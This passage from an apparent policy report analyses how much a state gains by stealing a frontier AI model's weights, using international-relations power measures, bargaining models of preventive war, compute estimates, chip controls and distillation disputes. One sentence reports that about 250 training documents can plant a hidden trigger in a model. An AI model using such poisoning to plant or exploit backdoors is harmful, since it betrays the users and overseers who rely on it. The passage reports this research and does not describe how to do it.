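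Even at PPP, if Chinese output grew three percentage points a year faster than American output and neither population changed, China would still need about 14 years to draw level on the net score. At market rates it would need about 40. Shaw combined the OECD's long-term growth forecasts with UN population projections, and projected that China's score would rise from about 20 percent of America's to about 80 percent by 2040, then level off. With fixed populations, that rise would require Chinese output to double relative to American output. Shaw warns that the forecast only extends current trends, and that the OECD's data are more favourable to China than Maddison's. The forecast does not include any theft of technology, but the growth it projects would move the score much further than a stolen model is likely to.

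### Both countries have the model

The calculation so far has held the United States still, but American firms would go on using the copied model too. When both countries gain, the ratio between their scores changes by

((1 + gain of the acquiring state) / (1 + gain of the leading state))²

If AI raises output by 10 percent in both countries, the ratio of their scores doesn't change. If China gains 10 percent and the United States 5, China's score at PPP rises from 44 to 48 percent of the American score. If the gains are reversed, it falls to 40 percent. A state could steal its rival's best model, become richer by using it, and still fall further behind because the rival gained more from AI, having more chips or better-prepared companies.

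This comparison still overstates the theft's effect, because China would have used AI without stealing anything. The effect is the difference between what China achieves with the stolen model and what it would have achieved with its own. If the United States gains 10 percent in either case, and China gains 10 percent with the stolen model but would have gained 8 percent with its own, the theft raises China's score at PPP from 42 to 44 percent of the American one. If China's own models would have added nothing, the theft raises the score from 36 to 44 percent. The second case seems unlikely, because Chinese open-weight models are already close to American ones.

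These figures leave out two possible benefits, lower security costs and greater military strength. A model that helped Chinese police watch the population with fewer officers would free resources for use abroad without raising GDP by the same amount. Beckley thinks China's internal security burden is very heavy, so such savings might matter more there than in most countries. A model that found flaws in an enemy's software or improved a missile design could add to military strength without adding noticeably to output, so the formula would leave out most of its value.

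Beckley's formula could also overstate the gain from a stolen model. Historically, countries with high income per person have usually also had good schools, capable officials and firms that could build complicated things, and the formula works as well as it does partly because income stands in for all of these. Income gained from one stolen tool would not bring them with it. The formula would count the extra income at full value, though the state might be no better at organising an army or replacing the tool when it became obsolete.

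## What war theories mean by the balance of power

Political scientists want to measure national power mainly because their theories connect it to the risk of war. But theorists of war use "power" to mean different quantities, and a stolen model would change some of them much sooner than others.

Power transition theorists see world politics as a hierarchy with one dominant state at the top. They expect conflict when a challenger becomes roughly as strong as the dominant state, especially if the challenger dislikes the existing order (Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, *Power Transition Theory*).

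Balance-of-power theorists expect rough equality to keep the peace, because no state is then strong enough to impose its will on the others. When one state gets too far ahead, its rivals arm themselves or form alliances against it.

Bargaining theorists argue that because fighting destroys some of what states are fighting over, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that a theory of war therefore has to explain why states fail to reach such a settlement. One of his explanations is that a state may expect to be weaker later.

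### Output and the ability to tax it

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who founded power transition theory in 1958, measured power by national output because he reasoned that a government can turn money into whatever it needs, including an army. His successors, including Kugler and Tammen in *Regional Challenge*, define a country's power as its total output weighted by political capacity, which is its government's ability to draw resources from its people.

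Researchers usually estimate political capacity from tax records. In *Assessing the Power of Nations*, Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021) compare the taxes a government collects with the most it could collect, given its exports, mining, farming, education and other characteristics. They multiply the result by a score based on life expectancy to get a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a challenger produces $20 trillion a year and has a political capacity of 0.6, while the dominant state produces $30 trillion and has a capacity of 0.5. The challenger has 67 percent of the dominant state's output, but 80 percent of its power when output is multiplied by capacity ($12 trillion against $15 trillion).

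Researchers in this tradition usually say that parity begins at that 80 percent mark and ends when the challenger is 20 percent ahead. The 80 percent cutoff is convenient for sorting cases, but nothing in the theory explains why a challenger at 81 percent should behave differently from one at 79.

Kugler and Tammen point out that the components of power change at different speeds. Population hardly changes in the short term, productivity can change faster, and political capacity is so volatile that they leave it out of their forecasts. Writing soon after the invasion of Iraq, they expected China to overtake the United States in thirty to fifty years.

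### Different measures, different transitions

Kugler also wrote a 2021 paper with Fisunoglu and others that dates the overtaking much earlier. China passed the United States in 1995 on CINC and in about 2015 on GDP at purchasing power parity. On GDP adjusted for political capacity, it came close to the American level in about 2019, partly because American political capacity had fallen.

Fisunoglu and colleagues reject the CINC date because few people would say that China has dominated world politics since 1995. That seems right, but choosing a measure because it matches what observers already believe is somewhat circular, particularly when researchers will use it to test a theory about those observers' governments.

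With the 2007 CINC scores and the IMF's GDP estimates for 2025, China falls on both sides of the parity range:

| Measure | China as a share of the United States | Position relative to the 80–120 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| CINC, 2007 | 140% | Above |
| GDP at PPP, 2025 | 134% | Above |
| GDP at market rates, 2025 | 63% | Below |
| Net score at PPP, 2025 | 44% | Below |
| Net score at market rates, 2025 | 10% | Below |

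A power transition theorist who uses PPP would conclude that the dangerous period has passed without a war, while one who uses market rates would conclude that it has not begun.

The choice of measure also affects the historical tests. Organski and Kugler used gross national product, which is similar to GDP, and found that transitions predicted war only among the few states competing for dominance. Houweling and Siccama later reported that transitions predicted war among all major powers, but they used different methods, a different measure of power and a different list of major powers, so it was unclear which change produced the stronger result.

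De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) repeated Houweling and Siccama's analysis with both CINC and GDP, and varied the list of major powers, in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*. They found substantial support for power transition theory, but how strong that support was depended heavily on the measure and the cases they included. Carsten Rauch (2017) argued that GDP and CINC identify different transitions. Beckley's objection to gross measures applies to both measures.

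Even a single measure of power can produce conflicting results. *The Balance of Power and War* includes a test that uses CINC scores and militarised confrontations between 1816 and 2014. The stronger state in a pair started the confrontation more often, which the author counts as support for balance-of-power theory. But unequal pairs had fewer confrontations, which supports power transition theory. He doesn't know why the results differ. Both may be true, since the stronger state could start most of the fights that occur even if very unequal pairs seldom fight. In both versions of the test, the balance of power changed the predicted risk of conflict by a negligible amount.

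### The combined strength of allies

Balance-of-power theorists measure strength by more than output. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern proponent, ranked states by population and territory, natural resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He wrote that a state's rank depends on how it scores on all of these, so great strength in one can't simply make up for weakness everywhere else. His view is closer to the minimum than to the average in the earlier example of three combining rules.

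Waltz's list doesn't include technology. Neither does the list by Hans Morgenthau, an earlier theorist, though it includes national morale and the quality of a country's diplomacy. Martin Wight, a British scholar, does include technological skill, but a thief doesn't acquire that skill by copying a model's weights.

The theory also requires a researcher to count allies. The IMF estimates Japan's 2025 GDP at about $4.3 trillion at market rates. If Japan left its alliance with the United States, the American side would lose more output than China could plausibly gain from years of using a stolen model. The researcher also has to judge how much of each ally's strength to count, because an ally may refuse to fight or may be able to defend only its own territory.

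### The odds of winning a war

In bargaining theory, the balance of power is the probability that each state would win a war. Suppose a leading state and an acquiring state dispute something worth 1 a year. A war would give all of it to the winner but destroy a tenth of its value. If the acquiring state has a 40 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.36 a year to it on average (0.4 × 0.9), and 0.54 to the leading state (0.6 × 0.9). These add up to 0.90, so a peaceful settlement would leave an extra 0.10 for them to share. Both would prefer any division that gave the acquiring state between 0.36 and 0.46 to war.

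The settlement can fail if the acquiring state will soon be stronger. It could promise not to demand more later, but no court enforces promises between states, and it would have every reason to break this one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that peace fails when the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning the amount that the states save by not fighting. For patient states, which value future benefits almost as much as present ones, the condition for a preventive war is

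Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the acquiring state's probability of winning and d is the share of the benefits that a war would destroy.

Suppose a stolen model would raise the acquiring state's probability of winning from 0.40 to 0.45. The left side of the condition is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, less than 0.1, so the peace holds. After the shift, the leading state has to concede 0.405 a year and keeps 0.595, more than the 0.54 it expects from fighting now.

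If the model would instead raise the probability by 0.30, to 0.70, the left side is 0.27 and the condition holds. The leading state would have to concede 0.63 and keep only 0.37, so it does better by attacking before its rival can use the model.

The smallest shift that can cause a war is d / (1 − d), which depends only on how destructive the war would be:

| Share of the benefits that war destroys | Smallest shift that leads to war | Shift of 0.05 | Shift of 0.30 |
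|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.04 | War | War |
| 10% | 0.11 | Peace | War |
| 25% | 0.33 | Peace | Peace |

A war between the United States and China could destroy far more than 25 percent of the benefits, because both have nuclear weapons. An acquiring state that starts at 0.40 can gain at most 0.60, which would not be enough to meet the condition if a war would destroy more than 37.5 percent of the benefits. This is a reason to doubt that a theft would lead the United States to attack China directly. It is a weaker reason to rule out a smaller operation, such as sabotage of the data centres running the stolen model, if American leaders thought they could keep the fighting limited.

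The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose both states value next year's benefits 5 percent less than this year's, and the acquiring state's probability of winning rises from 0.40 to 0.70. If the rise takes one year, waiting is worth about 0.40 a year to the leading state, and it prefers to fight. If the rise takes ten years in equal steps, waiting is worth about 0.62, because the leading state can take nearly everything in dispute during the early years. The acquiring state will accept this because it expects to do better later. A stolen model that armed forces could use within months is therefore more dangerous than one that gives them the same help over a decade.

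A leading state might instead cancel the shift by spending more on its own defences. Powell shows that this can also end in war, if paying for deterrence indefinitely costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet nuclear arsenal would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

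#### When the theft is secret

These calculations assume that both states know about the coming shift. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which states choose to make and other states may not detect. If rivals can see an investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they may not see it, a state is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

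This argument applies well to weight theft, because a theft may go unnoticed, whereas the data centres a state needs to train its own frontier model are hard to hide. Fear of a preventive attack is therefore less likely to deter theft than to deter a visible programme of the same military value.

Secrecy can also cause a war over a shift that would be too small to cause one if both states knew about it. Suppose the leading state doesn't know whether its rival has the stolen model, which would raise the rival's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.45. The rival would accept an offer of 0.405 in either case, leaving the leading state with 0.595. It would accept 0.36 only if it didn't have the model. The lower offer would leave the leading state with 0.64 if the rival accepted, but 0.495 on average if the rival had the model and fought.

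The lower offer is the better gamble if the leading state puts the chance of a theft below about 31 percent. A careful government could therefore take a real risk of war because it thought a theft was possible but unlikely. The rival can't remove the risk by announcing that it has the model, because a rival without the model would gain from making the same announcement. Fearon identifies this combination of private information and a reason to misrepresent it as one of the two main ways rational states end up at war.

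### Where model parity would register

By power transition theorists' measure, model parity would not affect the balance of power until the acquiring state's firms or tax officials had used the model enough to change national totals. At market exchange rates, China's output would have to rise about 26 percent relative to America's to reach the 80 percent threshold. That would take about eight years if China grew three percentage points a year faster. If a stolen model eventually made Chinese output 2 percent higher than it would have been with Chinese models, China would reach the threshold about eight months earlier. A 2 percent improvement in political capacity would have the same effect, for example if tax officials used the model to find hidden income. At PPP, China is already above the parity range, so the theft would only move it further above.

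Balance-of-power theorists would see a change once the model had strengthened the acquiring state's armed forces or economy, which would probably take years. Alliances can change sooner. The United States could respond to a theft by drawing its allies closer or giving their forces access to its best models. China could pass the stolen weights to Russia, so the theft might strengthen a whole coalition. The same 2 percent gain in Chinese output would be worth about $0.4 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of Japan's GDP, so allies' actions after a theft could easily affect this balance more than the theft itself.

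In bargaining theory, a stolen model could shift the balance of power as soon as the state that acquired it could use it in a war, even if nothing else about that state improved. Powell gives the example of a mountain pass or ridge that gives its holder a military advantage. Capturing the pass adds almost nothing to a country's output, population or steel production, but it can raise the country's chance of winning. A model that found flaws in a rival's air-defence software might do the same, depending on what the model can do and how quickly the rival repairs the flaws. But a stolen model that made China's factories much more productive might leave its chance of winning a war next year almost unchanged.

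Such a shift would be difficult to measure. Even Carroll and Kenkel's score, the closest thing to a general estimate of the odds of winning, would stay the same if a stolen model did not change CINC's six indicators. Finding out whether a theft had moved the odds by 0.05 or 0.30 would require estimating the stolen model's military effect directly, for example with war games, and two governments could easily get different answers from their own games.

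## What stolen weights leave out: computing power, know-how and the next model

A state that steals a frontier model's weights can use the model as soon as it has suitable hardware. How much the model helps its army or factories depends partly on how widely the state can run it, and the theft doesn't provide the chips for that. The state also doesn't get the training data, the methods and experience that produced the model, the developer's customers, or the next model, which the developer has probably begun training by then.

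### The number of copies

A state can run only as many copies of a model as its chips allow:

copies running = compute available for the model / compute per copy

A copy here means one stream of work, such as repairing a program or writing a report. A single set of weights in a machine's memory can serve thousands of streams at once, so a thief gains nothing by duplicating the files, and the theft itself adds no computing power.

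The best public figures for compute per copy come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates the output of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. It assumes that each weight takes up half a byte and that each user wants at least 35 tokens per second, a token being a short word or part of one. For every token, the rack has to do the arithmetic and also fetch the weights and the conversation so far from memory, and the slower process sets the pace. The calculation, adjusted to fit 111 real test runs, gives about 400,000 tokens per second on short requests, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That is enough to run about 11,400 copies at 35 tokens per second each.

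Long tasks need far more compute because the model has to take its whole input into account. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chips of this type could produce 20 billion tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. If a single rack slows by the same factor of 40, it runs about 290 copies.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from 27 October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI used customs records and production data, so the estimate reflects where the chips are, regardless of who owns them.

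Other counts give China somewhat more. In May 2025 Epoch AI put China at 15 percent and the United States at about three-quarters, but that count covered only large clusters of chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives about 11 percent for China from Epoch AI's data on chip owners, measured by the electrical power the chips draw. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, as a standard unit. ChinaTalk's estimate is 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents it takes as the world total.

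The table applies the October shares to a world total of 20 million and assumes that each country gives a tenth of its compute to the same model. One of Epoch AI's racks has about the computing power of 180 H100s.

| Input per request | Copies per rack | Copies in the United States | Copies in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 11,400 | 91 million | 13 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 3,400 | 27 million | 3.8 million |
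| 128,000 tokens | 290 | 2.3 million | 320,000 |

The absolute numbers are very rough and already too low, since world AI compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The ratio between the two countries is more reliable because it depends only on their shares of compute. With identical models, the United States runs about seven times as many copies as China in every row. To match what the United States could run on a tenth of its chips, China would have to give the stolen model 72 percent of its own, and those chips are already running and training Chinese models.

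Some of the American copies would be working for foreign customers, and private companies own the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes clear that national totals also don't show what the leading laboratories can use. These facts reduce the number of copies that the American government could quickly use for its own purposes. The Chinese government can probably redirect its country's chips more easily, but it would need to redirect a great many to make up a sevenfold difference.

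For a few narrow purposes, a stolen model needs little computing power. The trillion weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, so they would fit in the memory of four of Huawei's best AI chips. A model three times that size would need only about a dozen. Any government that can buy a small server could therefore use a stolen model to look for flaws in one important piece of software, or to advise a handful of weapons designers.

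### What the better model adds

As with economic output, China gains only the difference between the stolen model and its own best model. If the stolen model succeeds at 60 percent of the long tasks people give it and the best Chinese model at 50 percent, then 320,000 copies of the stolen model would finish as much work as 384,000 copies of the Chinese one. In that case, the theft would have the same effect as a fifth more chips.

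This assumes that the two models use the same compute per copy. American developers don't publish the size of their closed models, but they have more compute and less reason to save it, so their models may well need more compute to run. If the stolen model needed twice as much, China could run only 160,000 copies of it, which would finish 96,000 tasks in the time the Chinese model finished 160,000. A sensible government would then use the Chinese model for routine work and the stolen one for problems the Chinese model can't solve.

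The best argument that a theft could matter more than these sums suggest is that some tasks may be beyond a weaker model, no matter how many copies of it are run or how many times they try. A state that could suddenly do such a task would gain an ability that a count of its chips would miss. It is hard to say how often this happens. Weak models can overcome many failures by making more attempts, but that may not be enough to find an obscure flaw in well-tested software.

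### Controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. It bars sales to China of Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Rubin. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell China the older H200 case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity that American customers receive.

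Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Chinese government had already been keeping many of these chips out because it wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reports. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so those chips would have added about 30 percent to the two million H100-equivalents that the October shares imply for China.

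That is more than the one-fifth in the example above, and China could have gotten it without stealing anything. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Chinese companies can also get around the controls by renting chips abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule meant to stop them from using advanced Nvidia chips remotely in other countries' data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed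 H200 Chips to China* (2026). Rented chips are one of the two largest parts of ChinaTalk's total, so the rule could deprive Chinese firms of a lot of compute. It would probably make less difference to a state with stolen weights, because loading them onto a foreign company's machines would be foolish.

### Smuggled and home-made chips

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which would be roughly a third of China's compute. The researchers used two methods. One started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing, then added an allowance for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each. The two results overlap, but the combined range is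 wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected.

Other evidence suggests that the smuggling trade is large. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The median estimate is that smuggling has raised China's compute by about half, a much larger gain than the one-fifth from a somewhat better model.

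China also makes its own chips, most of them Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia produces the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the most favourable end of the estimate. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100. Huawei's software is also less mature, so the real gap is probably wider.

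Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The shortage is a particular handicap for running a model, because the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each token they produce. By Epoch AI's figures, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic unless a rack is serving many users at once. Half of Huawei's chips this year are a version with slower memory, which Huawei designed for the earlier stage, when the model takes in the user's input. Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of the version suited to generating tokens. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

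Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute. Even if its chips worked as well in practice as on paper, the whole site could run about 130,000 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 on long tasks. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about fourteen times as much compute.

Forecasts of the gap differ. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and its *AI chips* page shows the compute in newly sold chips worldwide doubling every nine months. Together, these suggest that the gap will widen, at least until Chinese memory production catches up. *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share of computing power will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. It counts all the chips that Chinese companies own, including foreign ones,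 so the two forecasts could both be right. Even with a 15 percent share, China could run only a small fraction as many copies of a model as the United States.

### Methods, data and customers

A thief can read a model's internal structure from its weights, but the weights don't contain the training text, the problems the developer gave the model, or the order in which it learned things.

Engineers carry much of the method in their heads, and economists call this tacit knowledge. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, compares it to the knowledge needed for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission on 30 April 2026, he argues that stolen designs would not make the machines easy to build, and that keeping one running takes decades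 of experience. He adds that companies are now writing down what their staff know so that AI systems can use it, and that an intruder can copy those records too. Someone who stole a developer's weights, code and internal notes would be much closer to building the next model than someone who stole only the weights.

How much this matters depends on who the thief is. A state with no AI laboratories could use and adapt a stolen model but not replace it. Several Chinese companies already train models close to the frontier, so they would need less of the missing know-how. They would also learn something from studying how a better model behaves.

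The stolen model could help the thieves most in training their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways that developers use a stronger model to train a weaker one. They have it write practice problems and solutions, collect its step-by-step reasoning, use it to remove bad examples from their data, and have it grade the weaker model's work. American companies try to hide their models' reasoning and close suspicious accounts, but neither measure would stop a thief who had the weights.

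But the thief would have to run the stolen model on its own chips, which could otherwise be training the new model. When a Chinese company distils from an American model over the internet, the American company's data centres run that model, which CNAS counts as one of the main attractions for firms short of chips. For a state with a tenth of the world's compute, the stolen weights would therefore be better to distil from, but would use more of its own compute.

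Stealing a model's weights also doesn't bring in its developer's customers, whose revenue pays for the next model. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that a frontier training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

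A better model wouldn't necessarily bring in customers. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study of which models people use around the world, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) note that most users have free access and never directly encounter price differences between models. A Chinese company that sold access to a stolen model would also risk exposing the theft, because the original developer might recognise its own model's answers.

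### How a stolen model ages

Developers release better models every few months, so a stolen model gradually loses its advantage. How long the advantage lasts depends on how far behind the thief was. In May 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models four months behind closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to trail by about half a year.

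The House Homeland Security Committee argues in its November report that the six-month assumption no longer holds in cybersecurity. Its example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, and the more important difference is that Zhipu published its model's weights, so anyone can use it.

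Suppose the best American and Chinese models improve at the same steady rate, and China is six months behind. If China steals the best American model on the day of its release and uses it at once, the stolen model is six months ahead of China's own. A month later it is five months ahead. After six months Chinese developers have a model just as good, so the stolen one no longer adds anything.

The total benefit is the lead added up over the time it lasts. On a graph it is a triangle, with an area of half the starting lead squared. The starting lead is the usual lag, plus any extra months if the developer has not yet released the model, minus the time the thief needs to put it to use:

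total benefit = (lag + months before release − delay)² / 2

| What the thief takes | Delay before use | Starting lead | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly released model | None | 6 months | 18 |
| A newly released model | 2 months | 4 months | 8 |
| A model 3 months before its release | None | 9 months | 40.5 |
| A model 3 months before its release | 2 months | 7 months | 24.5 |

Because the lead counts twice, small changes in it make a large difference. A two-month delay more than halves the value of stealing a released model, and taking a model three months before its release more than doubles it. Armies and large companies often need more than two months to adopt new software, so some stolen models would be obsolete before these organizations were ready to use them.

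An unreleased model would also add more because rivals cannot study it while the developer keeps it private. Once a developer sells access to a model, rivals can test it, learn from its answers and, in some cases, distil from it. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, and he said China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He thinks AI companies are also tempting targets because they hold lists of thousands of unrepaired software flaws that their models have found.

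The steady rates are a simplification. If Chinese developers used the stolen model to help train their own next models, those models would also be better, and some of the benefit would outlast the six months. A thief with lasting access to a developer's network could also take each new model as it appeared and never fall behind, which would be a far more serious loss than one set of weights. A model might also speed up the work of building its successor, which would make an early copy much more valuable.

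### The dispute over distillation

The lag is this short while distillation is going on, and the American and Chinese governments disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CNN, the agencies said the firms got around American restrictions through a grey market of proxy services. The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of how these companies develop models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

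The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, said Chinese AI reflected the country's self-reliance and strength in science, and told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. In CNN's account, neither answered the specific claims about proxy services.

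CNAS had made the most detailed public case in June. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint against three Chinese companies totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from about 6.4 billion tokens in one important stage of its training. If the three companies took equal shares, each got between eight and twenty times that amount. CNAS overstates the difference by describing it as "orders of magnitude", but each share would still be a lot of high-quality material. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

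This is good evidence that Chinese companies distil a great deal, but it doesn't show how far behind they would be if they stopped. CNAS explains that to find out, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation or from a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills. CNAS argues that competent firms wouldn't put so much effort into distillation unless it was worthwhile. That is a reasonable inference, but a firm might do it just to save a few weeks or a few million dollars.

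The House committee's report of 20 November reached a similar conclusion to the agencies', but not independently, since its review drew on their advisory. The company records it obtained came from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, which it chose in order to study how American firms adopt Chinese models. Those records would be better evidence of why Americans use Chinese AI than of how Chinese developers trained it. Much of the public evidence in the dispute comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which know their own systems best but also compete with the firms they accuse. The government's classified evidence may be stronger.

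Lohn told the commission that it is unclear whether distillation breaks U.S. laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage.

The value of stolen weights depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If distillation contributes little, they would stay about six months behind without it. If they depend on it and American companies stop it, the lag could grow. If the lag reached twelve months, the total benefit of stealing a newly released model would rise from 18 to 72 by the same formula. Better defences against distillation would therefore make stolen weights more valuable, which gives American companies a reason to improve their protection against distillation and theft at the same time.

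### How much China wants the frontier

Lohn thinks China's motives are mixed, although nearly everything so far in this report has assumed that China wants the best American model. He warns Americans against assuming that the Chinese share their "fixation on being at the bleeding edge". American companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, he told the commission, while China is trying to spread its AI as widely as possible. Chinese companies offer free models that are good enough for many purposes, which takes customers from American firms and weakens the influence that the United States would have as the world's supplier.

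He points out that China blocks American AI services with its internet controls, even though it could learn from them, and discourages its companies from buying American chips. It may fear that the United States would cut off access in a crisis. The Chinese government also worries about what developers might have hidden in their models. Anthropic has shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. China might therefore hesitate to rely on a stolen American model for anything important, because copying the weights doesn't reveal everything the model will do.

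The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) similarly describes China as organising its AI effort around open models and rapid deployment. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent use across the economy by 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Chinese firms' ability to use AI that widely is a separate matter from owning the best model.

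This strategy is partly a response to a shortage of chips. Rhodium, a research firm, attributes China's emphasis on cheap models largely to American chip controls, and it thinks China has not abandoned the frontier race. In a July memo to employees, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, reaffirmed the company's goal of artificial general intelligence. If China pursues wide adoption because it lacks chips, a stolen frontier model would be attractive but hard to exploit. If China would pursue wide adoption even with enough chips, the model would be less attractive.

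A stolen model is also awkward to use for gaining influence. China's influence comes from models that anyone can download, and *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) treats open models as a way for developers in both countries to seek influence. Publishing the weights of a stolen American model would reveal the theft to its developer, the only company able to compare them with the originals. It would be safer to use the stolen model privately to train a Chinese one and publish that instead.

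Lohn thinks the incentive to steal models is growing. The best models now give their owners a tactical advantage, especially in finding flaws in other countries' software, and a government that wants that advantage has good reason to keep the model to itself. It doesn't need customers or millions of copies to use the model this way.

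## How a technology raises a country's economic power

A government that wants to find flaws in a rival's software can run a stolen model in secret on a few machines, but raising a country's output requires thousands of firms to change how they work. Political scientists disagree about how new technologies have made some countries richer and more powerful than others. Some think the gains go to the country that controls a new industry, in which case stealing a technology would seriously harm its owner. Others think they go to the country that uses the technology most widely, which would make theft much less important.

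### Dominating a new industry

According to leading-sector theory, a country becomes powerful by gaining early dominance in a new, fast-growing industry, called a leading sector. Scholars often cite cotton textiles in the first industrial revolution, chemicals in the second, and semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s. According to a review published by the IMF (2024), historians such as Paul Kennedy, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, popularised the theory.

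According to leading-sector theory, a country gains economic power when its inventors make a breakthrough and its firms take over the resulting industry before foreigners can compete. With no serious rivals, the firms can charge well above their costs. These monopoly profits pay for more research, and the industry's growth spills over to its suppliers and customers. The gains come while the industry is young, and shrink as other countries learn to make the same goods.

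If the theory is right, a government should try to produce brilliant inventors, spend heavily on advanced research and stop foreigners from copying the results. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks American policy towards China follows this logic. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he cites export controls on advanced AI chips as an example.

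### Spreading a technology across the economy

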